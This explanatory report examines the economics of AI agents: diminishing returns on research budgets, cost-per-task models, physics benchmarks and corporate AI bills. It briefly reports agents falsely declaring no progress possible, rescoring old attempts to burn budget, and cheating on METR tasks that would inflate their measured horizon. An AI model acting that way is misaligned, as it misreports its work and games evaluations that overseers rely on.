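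Pushing agents to use more of their budget worked badly. When the software prompted agents to keep going, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent claiming that no further progress was possible, with more than half the budget left on average. When agents had to use 95% of the budget before they could finish, they repeatedly rescored old attempts to use it up. METR also urged its agents to continue, so some of the money it spent may have gone to unproductive work.

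Even so, better prompting might not change METR's conclusion much. If it doubled Opus 4.8's gain to 3%, the horizon would rise to about $7,500, still only 3% of the human work on the contest. Other changes to a set-up can have little effect. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes agents that built a search tool for telecoms fault reports. Varying the number and type of agents made a negligible difference to the best result.

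#### Money spent on poor answers

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) estimated how much of their spending AI agents waste. They gave 12 models a client's money to buy data and answer financial questions, which is a different job from AI research. If an answer earned 80% of the available points, they counted 20% of its cost as wasted. If a purchasing task failed, they counted its full cost. With spending divided equally between purchasing tasks and research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, $21.0 of every $100, and GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, $70.8. Over $19 of Fable 5.2's $21 went on inference for research answers that lost points.

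All 12 models lost a larger share of the points when Chen and colleagues gave expensive questions more weight. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the points when every question counted equally, but 65.5% when each was weighted by its cost. This does not prove that the extra spending was useless, because hard questions probably cost more and earn lower scores, and a cheaper attempt might have scored even less. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the agents to the models.

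### Research without a score to improve

All these tests give an agent something to measure, but much research does not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for tokens and separate credit for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

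The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then built their papers around negative results. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

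A larger budget probably would not have saved these papers, since one agent used just over a third of its token budget and the other about 40%. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They stopped making important progress long before the budget became a limit, so a horizon measured in dollars has little meaning here.

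Poor software does not seem to be the whole explanation. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months answering the same questions themselves, which may have made them less open to another approach.

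### Whether newer models reach further

The Decoder points out that the models METR tested predate Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Prime Intellect tested all three in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs by 18 models in August 2026. These runs used a different version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600.

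Every run used eight chips, so chip costs grew in proportion to time. The elasticities in the table compare the steps each model had saved after 24 hours with the total it had saved by the end.

| Model | Steps saved in 24 hours | Steps saved by the end | Length of run | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 days | 0.32 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 days | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 days | 0.82 |
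| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 days | 0.36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 170 | 185 | 2.0 days | 0.12 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Its returns diminished, but it was still finding improvements after a week. A typical run would look worse because Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising one.

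None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and most had similar ideas. The best ones ran their experiments more carefully, repeating tests when the results were close and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the method. Retrying one such idea saved Fable 5 another 31 steps. Newer models can therefore get further by searching the same kinds of ideas more thoroughly.

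Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that computing efficiency is rising faster than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the best models' computing efficiency has doubled about every 3 months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The next model may therefore find the same improvements with much less computing but reach only a slightly better final result.

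#### More runs instead of longer ones

A buyer can also pay for several runs and keep the best. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with up to three runs, choosing the best by its score on practice data and counting the cost of all the runs. The benefit depends on how much the results vary. In Prime Intellect's tests, two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the better one would beat their average by about 27 steps. If results follow a bell curve, a third run would add only about 13 more.

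Continuing a good run gave better returns. Fable 5 saved an average of 37 further steps per extra day, and Opus 5 saved about 66. But Prime Intellect chose those runs because they looked promising, and a buyer has to launch several runs to find one worth continuing.

With heavy spending, AI agents can beat people even when each extra gain is expensive. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks of May. Opus 4.7 got the number of steps down to 2,930, while the human best was 2,990. The work took about 14,000 chip-hours, or $35,000 at $2.50 an hour, and improved on the human result by 2%. By August the human record was down to 2,600.

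### What the mathematics results add

AI quickly became more capable in mathematics during 2026. In February OpenAI tried ten research problems from a public challenge, First Proof, and judged that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had posed the problem in 1946. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten open problems.

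In October OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. This partly fits Terence Tao's earlier remark that AI was solving the easiest of Erdős's problems. But the easiest problems for a model may be ones that people have found very hard. The ten problems from August had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade.

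The October results are weak evidence about the returns to further spending, because they give roughly one point on each problem's curve. Suppose OpenAI tried the other 3,628 problems again. Progress on another 9% of them would add about 340 problems, nearly doubling the total for twice the money. If the model made progress on only ten, the elasticity would be about 0.04. Both outcomes are consistent with 372 successes on the first attempt.

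Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find its ten solutions in August would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Willison (2026) took this as the price of each solution and noted that OpenAI did not say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. If the figure covers all ten, the average is $200. If every attempt cost that much, 4,000 attempts would cost $800,000, or about $2,150 for each of the 372 successes.

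## Whether longer tasks cost agents more than they cost people

An eight-hour task costs a firm about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. For agents the cost could rise faster, because they fail more often on longer tasks and failed attempts also cost money. A laboratory that gave its agents longer and longer tasks might then end up spending more than the work was worth. Researchers disagree about whether this is happening, although both sides rely on the same tests by METR.

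### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argued in December 2025 that the best agents may be getting more expensive relative to people. He calculates a model's hourly cost using a task as long as its time horizon, dividing the cost of running the model on the task by the number of hours the task would take a person. Claude Opus 4.1 had a two-hour horizon, so if a two-hour task used $20 of tokens, the model's hourly cost would be $10.

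Ord read his figures off a METR chart that shows how the horizons of several models grew as METR allowed more spending on each task. On each model's curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

Models available in 2025, each measured at the task length where it was cheapest per hour, ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Agents became much more expensive on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A task 2.7 times as long cost almost 25 times as much, so the elasticity of task length with respect to cost was only 0.3. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that a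 person would do for $180, and it would fail half the time.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's horizon trend. But he had only a handful of models and did not plot their costs against their release dates. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which was particularly expensive, and Ord would not be surprised if the true costs were several times lower.

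### Why the same data can give a much lower figure

A critic who reanalysed METR's data in 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. They selected tasks close to each model's horizon, kept the successful runs and compared their token costs with what a person would have charged. Frontier models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's rate for human labour. The percentage had not risen as models' horizons lengthened, and among successful runs it was no higher on long tasks than on short ones.

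The critic also asked how quickly horizons would have grown if firms had refused to pay more than a fraction of the human cost for any task. They would have grown almost as quickly, with the doubling time staying between 3.0 and 3.3 months whether there was no cap or a cap of 1/32 of the human cost.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between what a model may spend on a task and what it does spend. METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, and most runs finish well below it. If METR raised the limit from $5 to $10, GPT-5 might complete a few more four-hour tasks. Because METR fits a single success curve to tasks of all lengths, these successes would lengthen the estimated horizon a little, perhaps to 1.6 hours. Ord's method would then divide $10 by 1.6 hours, although only the four-hour tasks needed that much money. The critic estimates that GPT-5's successful runs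 on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon did not reach that range until the limit was above $10.

The critic's figure is closer to the bill firms would pay for work of this length, but it is still too low because they also pay for failed runs. At the horizon, there is one failure for every success. If each failure used up a $10 budget, a success would cost $11.29 instead of $1.29, which is still only about 6% of what a person would charge for an hour and a half. When the critic included failures, the median cost rose for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but hardly changed for most other models.

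Ord's curves show how steeply the returns to a bigger budget fall, so they are more useful to a laboratory that wants an existing model to do longer tasks. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates these falling returns from the effect of better models. An agent's bill can grow because its tasks are bigger or because it uses more computing for each hour of human work it replaces, but only the second makes agents less competitive. Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's do, until the model nears its limit and costs climb much faster. Each better model can do longer tasks before this happens.

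He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from moving the limit. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, because it probably took much more computing relative to human cost. Greenblatt used invented numbers to draw the curves he expected, but the critic's measurements fit those curves.

### When success halves with every horizon

Firms may also want agents to attempt tasks well beyond their horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of what happens then. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. A long task is a chain of short ones, and a failure anywhere ruins the whole. If h is the agent's horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

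P = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a two-hour horizon completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and one in sixteen eight-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

On METR's data, the model fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Controlled tests also give it some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that this kind of decline best described success in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the other eight, strong AI models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed.

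Hamilton (2026) fitted a gentler alternative in which the risk of failure can change as the task goes on. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

P = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is less than 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about one in five eight-hour tasks, compared with one in sixteen under Ord's model. A person with the same horizon would complete almost a third.

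Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that Hamilton was probably right. But Hamilton's curve fits no better overall than METR's, and the two differ greatly for very short and very long tasks, where there is little data.

### Paying for retries and checks

A firm can run a failed task again. If every try has the same chance of success, P, the firm needs 1/P tries on average, so the expected cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by P, a measure that METR includes in its survey. Suppose an agent costs c for each human hour of the task. Under the constant failure rate, a success then costs

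c·t·2^(t/h)

A person who charges w an hour costs w·t. The agent is therefore cheaper as long as

t < h·log₂(w/c)

An agent that costs 3% of the human wage stays cheaper than a person on tasks up to about five times its horizon. Halving its price raises that limit by only one horizon, whereas doubling its horizon doubles the limit. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combines Ord's model with real inference prices and similarly concludes that the horizon is the only parameter that matters much.

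Somebody also has to find out whether each try worked. If a check takes a person a fraction r of the task's length, the cost of a success becomes

(c + r·w)·t·2^(t/h)

The table below is illustrative and assumes a two-hour horizon, an agent that costs $3.60 an hour, a person who costs $120 an hour, and checks that take a fifth as long as the task. The last column uses Hamilton's formula with a κ of 0.6.

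| Task length | Person | Average tries, constant rate | Tokens only, constant rate | Tokens and checks, constant rate | Tokens and checks, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $240 | 2 | $14 | $110 | $110 |
| 4 hours | $480 | 4 | $58 | $442 | $316 |
| 8 hours | $960 | 16 | $461 | $3,533 | $1,085 |
| 12 hours | $1,440 | 64 | $2,765 | $21,197 | $2,524 |

With a constant failure rate, the cost of checking lowers the agent's limit from 5.1 horizons to 2.1, and free tokens would raise it only to 2.3. With a falling failure rate, the cost of checking lowers the limit from about 15 horizons to 3.5. A firm with a reliable automatic test could therefore give its agents much longer tasks than a firm whose staff had to read every result, even if both paid the same for tokens.

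Firms can avoid much of this expense by checking the work in stages. If staff divide an eight-hour task into four two-hour stages and have the agent repeat each one until it succeeds, the task costs $442 under either model. The cost then grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for a person. This works only if somebody can judge the unfinished work, which is often difficult in research.

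Counting cheating as success can make an agent look far more capable than it is. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR put this model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so nobody has good measurements of how often the newest models succeed at work that takes people weeks.

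### Tasks that fail every time

The retry formula assumes that a new try is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. It never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

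Suppose the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed third. One try at every task would solve 50% of them, a second try would raise this to 58% and a third try to 62.5%, but no number of tries would solve more than two-thirds. If the tries were independent, the second would raise the share solved to 75% and the third to 87.5%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The paper also proves that success curves like METR's cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

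A firm that pays for retries needs to know which explanation is right. If agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, repeating a long task several times may be worthwhile. If the task is too hard for the agent, the firm should give up after a try or two and hire a person. The second case is close to Cunningham's claim that agents do a task cheaply or not at all.

Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task stay equally hard when the task gets longer, as a constant failure rate per minute would require. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. Dividing a task into stages might therefore make each step more reliable and save on retries.

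### What physics research costs

A long calculation can now cost very little. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly for $116.28 in total, or under $3 each on average. At Ord's rate for an engineer, an eight-hour day costs $960, about 400 times as much.

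The weaker models' results seem to fit Cunningham's claim. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the problems, all of which Astra also solved, for $1.39 per correct answer, compared with Astra's $2.37. It failed on the other 23 even though Chandra and colleagues set no limit on spending, so a buyer who wanted those answers needed a better model.

A computer could check the agent's answer to every problem against a known one, but a physicist with a new question has no known answer to check against. Experts can get these calculations wrong too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers as errors, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

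Astra did much worse on whole research projects. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 56 projects that had each taken physicists at least two weeks. The agents had to choose their methods, do the research and write a paper. At its highest effort setting, Astra's attempts cost $26.91 on average, and 23.2% of them passed.

The original projects had taken about 143 hours of work on average, roughly 18 times as long as an eight-hour calculation. Astra's cost per attempt was only about 12 times as high for the projects, but its cost per success was 49 times as high, at about $116 compared with $2.37, because most attempts at the projects failed. Even so, $116 is less than 1% of what 143 hours of human work would cost at $120 an hour. The comparison is rough, since projects differ from calculations in much more than length.

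Retrying solved few additional projects. Astra solved 30.4% of projects when given three attempts at each, but would have solved about 55% if the attempts had succeeded or failed independently of one another. The two extra attempts cost about $54 per project, or roughly $750 for each additional project solved.

Expert checking would probably cost more than the tokens. You and colleagues used automatic tests and an AI reviewer, which relied on reference results and marking criteria from the physicists who had done the original work. If an expert spent four hours reviewing each new paper at $120 an hour, the reviews would add about $2,070 per success, 18 times the cost of the tokens.

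### What each answer means for spending

If agents can either do a task cheaply or not do it at all, spending on them stays small until they can do more tasks. At 3% of the human cost, work that takes $10 million in salaries would cost $300,000 with agents. If agents also failed once for every success, and each failure cost as much as a success, the total would be $600,000.

Firms have a reason to keep spending when an agent's costs rise smoothly with task length. Greenblatt suggests that in fields where results are easy to check, an agent might need eight times as much computing to complete a task twice as long. Its cost relative to a person's would then quadruple each time the task length doubled. A firm that started at 3% of the human cost could give agents tasks almost six times as long before they became as expensive as people. It would then be spending about 190 times as much on each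 task as it did at the start, for about six times as much work.

These large bills might not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out. Because the cost of a fixed capability falls quickly, a task that was barely affordable with the best model could cost a small fraction of a salary within a year or two.

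## What companies' AI bills show

Businesses' spending on AI agents rose steeply in early 2026 and had exceeded many budgets by spring. Companies set caps and switched to cheaper models, and by autumn total spending was barely growing. The slowdown could mean that further spending would bring little return, or only that managers are getting a new cost under control.

### The surge and the overrun budgets

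The rise began before 2026. Ramp issues corporate cards and handles bill payments, so it can see what its customers buy. According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to the consulting firm Bain, token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew 450%. That implies slower growth in spending, of about 2.8-fold.

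Agents then pushed bills up again. In April, Orosz (2026) wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that spending on agents had "exploded" at many technology companies within two or three months.

In the best-known case, Uber ranked teams by how much they used AI tools and spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, found it hard to connect the extra use of Claude Code with better features for customers, saying, "That link is not there yet."

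Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports. An engineer with two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year. Willison (2026) notes that this is 11% of the median pay package of Uber's software engineers, $330,000, and takes that share as a hint of what the tools are worth to the company. Under Cunningham's rule, though, a cap shows where managers think another dollar of spending would return less than a dollar, so the tools' total value could be several times higher than the cap.

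*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T were also capping employees' use by mid-June. Apple already had a cap and lowered it in the autumn, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026). Angelo cites a report that Microsoft instead began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to its own product, GitHub Copilot. Anthropic lost revenue, but Microsoft's engineers may be using agents as much as before.

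### Tokens spent to climb a leaderboard

Some of the tokens that companies paid for in the spring produced nothing useful. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use by the company's more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026) in Fortune. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps over $100 million after discounts, and describes much of the work at the top of the leaderboard as throwaway. Meta took the leaderboard down within days of the first press report.

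Even $100 million may be too high. A bill of $900 million for 60.2 trillion tokens is about $15 per million, but American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million in March, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Agents mostly reread stored text, which is cheap. At the average price, Meta's month would have cost about $69 million, or roughly $800 per employee instead of $10,600. An outsider who estimates a bill from token counts alone can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

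Amazon employees ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their rankings on an internal leaderboard, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. The pointless tasks raised Amazon's cloud costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29, according to the Miami Herald. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had asked staff to stop running AI for its own sake, as Fortune (2026) also reported in July.

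It is unclear how much of the surge came from such contests. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Ranked by token count, that engineer would appear alongside a colleague who used tokens just to win a title. Roytburg also points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the technology they urge employees to use, so their internal spending is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would pay for.

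### How Uber steadied its bill as use grew

Uber's later figures show how much waste a company can cut. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that Uber's agents made 9.4 times as many requests a week in August as in February, while total AI spending stayed roughly stable from April. Axios reported the same figures in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). The two periods differ, so these figures do not mean that the cost of a request fell 9.4-fold. On a single model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, so Uber could make about 50% more requests for the same money.

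Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, breaks the bill into six numbers that multiply together:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Weekly users grew sevenfold, so requests per user rose by only about a third. Uber wanted both numbers to keep growing and looked for savings in the other terms.

Uber saved money partly by storing conversations for longer. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes or twice that price for an hour, and rereading it costs a tenth of the normal price. Uber's engineers often paused for more than five minutes, so with five-minute storage the software had to store the whole conversation again. With one such pause, five-minute storage costs 2.5 times the input price and one-hour storage costs 2.1 times. Each further pause within the hour increases the saving.

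Uber also stopped loading descriptions of every available tool into each session, which had added 50,000–70,000 tokens to every turn. In one test, fetching 50 rows from a database table with many columns used more than 1.4 million tokens when the model read the full response, but only 900 tokens when a script fetched the data and returned a summary.

Savings like these can keep a bill flat while agents do more work, but a firm can make most of them only once. If Uber's use of agents keeps growing, its bill should rise again unless prices fall or its engineers find more waste. Uber has also loosened its spending rules. By August employees had a single allowance for all their interactive tools, with alerts as they approached it, and managers could approve higher spending.

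Agents now account for more than 70% of Uber's pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, reports that Uber has switched to tracking how quickly it delivers useful features, because one agent task can generate many pull requests without helping customers much.

### The gap between companies

A few well-known companies may not be typical. The Ramp AI Index covers card and bill payments by more than 70,000 American businesses that use Ramp. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that firms in the top 1% spent $7,449 per employee per month on AI, 14.1% more than a month earlier. The median firm spent $11.38, about the price of one business chatbot subscription. Later figures come from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* and from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*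 by Ara Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist.

| Monthly AI spending per employee | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June edition | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July spending | $7,976 (revised from about $7,400) | about $650 | $11.95 |
| October spending | about $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

Between the June and November editions, spending in the top group grew 37%, or about 6.5% a month. It would have nearly doubled at June's growth rate. Median spending rose 43%, but the top group still spent more than 600 times the median.

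Kharazian says 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Most of that 1% are venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services. If venture funding became scarce, many of them could cut their spending at once, even if agents were as useful as before.

The index doesn't show research spending separately. It combines chatbot subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented chips, according to TechInformed, so a start-up that trains its own model can look like a heavy user of agents. In October engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, but engineering includes routine maintenance as well as research. Customer service accounted for another 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, does mention an Nvidia executive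 who spent more on AI for his research team than on its pay. But this is only one team, at a company that sells the chips agents run on, so it is weak evidence about other companies.

Ramp sells software for managing AI spending and a service that directs requests to different models, so it benefits when customers worry about their AI bills. Its payment records are still better evidence of spending than a survey of what managers remember.

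### What the extra tokens bought

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and their token costs, reports that the median cost of a developer using AI at a typical company rose from about $5 a month in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. The mean across all users in May was $248, close to the $260 that Anthropic's figure of $13 a day would give over 20 working days. More than half of users still cost less than $100.

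Some of these increases did not reflect more work. Anthropic charged the same price per token for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but the new model split text into more tokens. Jellyfish found that this change raised light users' weekly costs by about 21% and heavy users' by 15%. Anthropic also moved from flat fees to charges based on use, Angelo reports, so a heavy user's monthly bill could jump without any change in use.

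Jellyfish compared token use with merged pull requests, which are code changes that a team had accepted, at 324 companies. The first 0.7 million tokens brought almost 11 merged pull requests per million. Each further million brought fewer than one, and output fell between two of the higher-use groups.

This comparison is between different users, so the apparent steep drop in returns may not reflect what happens when the same person spends more. Light users may write much of their code by hand, which would make their few tokens look very productive. Heavy users may build prototypes that they never merge. Jellyfish suggests these prototypes as one reason for the flat curve, along with rewards for token use and the difficulty of coordinating many agents.

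Even if the curve is right and each extra million tokens produces little, heavy spending could be sensible. Jellyfish calculated that a firm profits most from the lowest fifth of token use if it values a typical merged pull request at less than $37, and from the highest fifth if it values one at more than $69. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, $69 pays for about 35 minutes' work.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

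One advisory firm, Gartner, forecasts that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. It assumes that use will grow, model prices will rise, and suppliers will bill by the token instead of selling fixed-price seats. Gartner expects prices to rise because suppliers have to pay for infrastructure and become profitable.

By spring 2026, the heaviest user in Jellyfish's data had bills of about $12,500 a month, as much as a junior American developer's salary. The mean bill was $248 a month. To reach the same level by the end of 2028, it would have to grow 50-fold, or by 13–14% every month, and it would have to grow faster still to match the average developer's salary. Costs rose faster than 13–14% a month in the months before May, but spending by Ramp's top group has since grown at about half that rate.

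Prices have also fallen, contrary to the forecast. The average price per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp, and fell another 21% in October. In a separate study that Angelo describes, Gartner expects the cost of running advanced models to fall 90% between 2025 and 2030. If costs do fall that much, prices can rise only if suppliers keep the savings, which the current price war makes difficult.

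### Spending in the autumn

Spending per employee in Ramp's top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp's explanations were that engineers were on holiday, prices were falling, and some companies had made cheaper models the default. But spending reached $10,200 in October, 9% more than in September, so September's figure must have been about $9,400. That would be 30% above August's, unless Ramp later revised August upwards as it had July. The top 1% is a small group and its average swings widely, so one month's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

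Growth in total spending slowed more clearly. Spending grew 1.65% in October, when prices fell 21%, which implies that businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens. As on OpenRouter, falling prices roughly offset the growth in use. In November spending grew only 0.6% (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*), and spending per employee fell in all three groups. Thanksgiving probably reduced both figures.

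Kharazian now attributes the declines mainly to price cuts across all kinds of model, not to firms choosing weaker ones. Businesses tend to move to more expensive models as they gain experience. These models account for 25.2% of a firm's AI spending when it first starts to spend seriously, and 64% by its 21st month.

OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing, at least for a while. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Some of its business customers appear to have moved to Anthropic. Kharazian's figures and his December update show that spending on OpenAI's models fell by about 4% over October and November combined, while spending on Anthropic's rose by about 6%. OpenAI's revenue also includes consumer subscriptions, which have little to do with agents.

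Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues directly is harder. In May their combined revenue was running at more than $70 billion a year, according to an analyst quoted by Roytburg. Reports in September gave a figure of $70 billion for OpenAI alone, but Axios later explained that this included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do. A change in accounting can therefore add $20 billion to reported revenue without any customer buying more.

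### Levelling off or adjusting

Businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens in October, which they would have had no reason to do if agents had run out of profitable work. Demand is still growing as prices fall. But the earlier simplified model predicts a flat bill like this one once agents have found about 63% of the value within their reach, so the autumn figures are also consistent with diminishing returns on existing work.

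Growth in spending also slows as firms gain experience. According to Kharazian, a typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, but by month 18 growth has fallen to 6.8% a month. Kharazian cites this slowdown as evidence against limitless demand, but growth of 6.8% a month would still more than double spending in a year.

The share of businesses paying for AI fell to 43.8% in September 2025, which Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* treated as a possible warning. The fall proved temporary, and the 2026 surge followed within months. By October 2026 the share was 56.8%, though Ramp had changed its method in between.

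In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give another explanation for slow growth. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, spending could pause while firms work out how to use agents, then rise again even if the models stay the same.

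The wide gap between using AI and spending much on it fits their argument. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Yet the median firm in Ramp's data spends about $16 per employee a month on AI. The two groups differ, and McKinsey's includes many large companies, but organisations can clearly use AI regularly without spending much on it.

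The evidence from engineering teams is more direct. Jellyfish found that 84% of active users never ran more than two agents at once, which it attributes to the limits of human attention. It also found that output rose about fourfold with AI use where a company kept its code in a few well-organised places, but fell slightly where the code was most scattered. Uber built a searchable map of its code and data for its agents. In one test, Medisetty reports, an agent with the map answered a question correctly in 38 seconds, while the same model without it took 20 minutes and got the answer wrong. Such preparation takes time, and until a firm has done it, its agents may use most of any extra tokens on failed searches.

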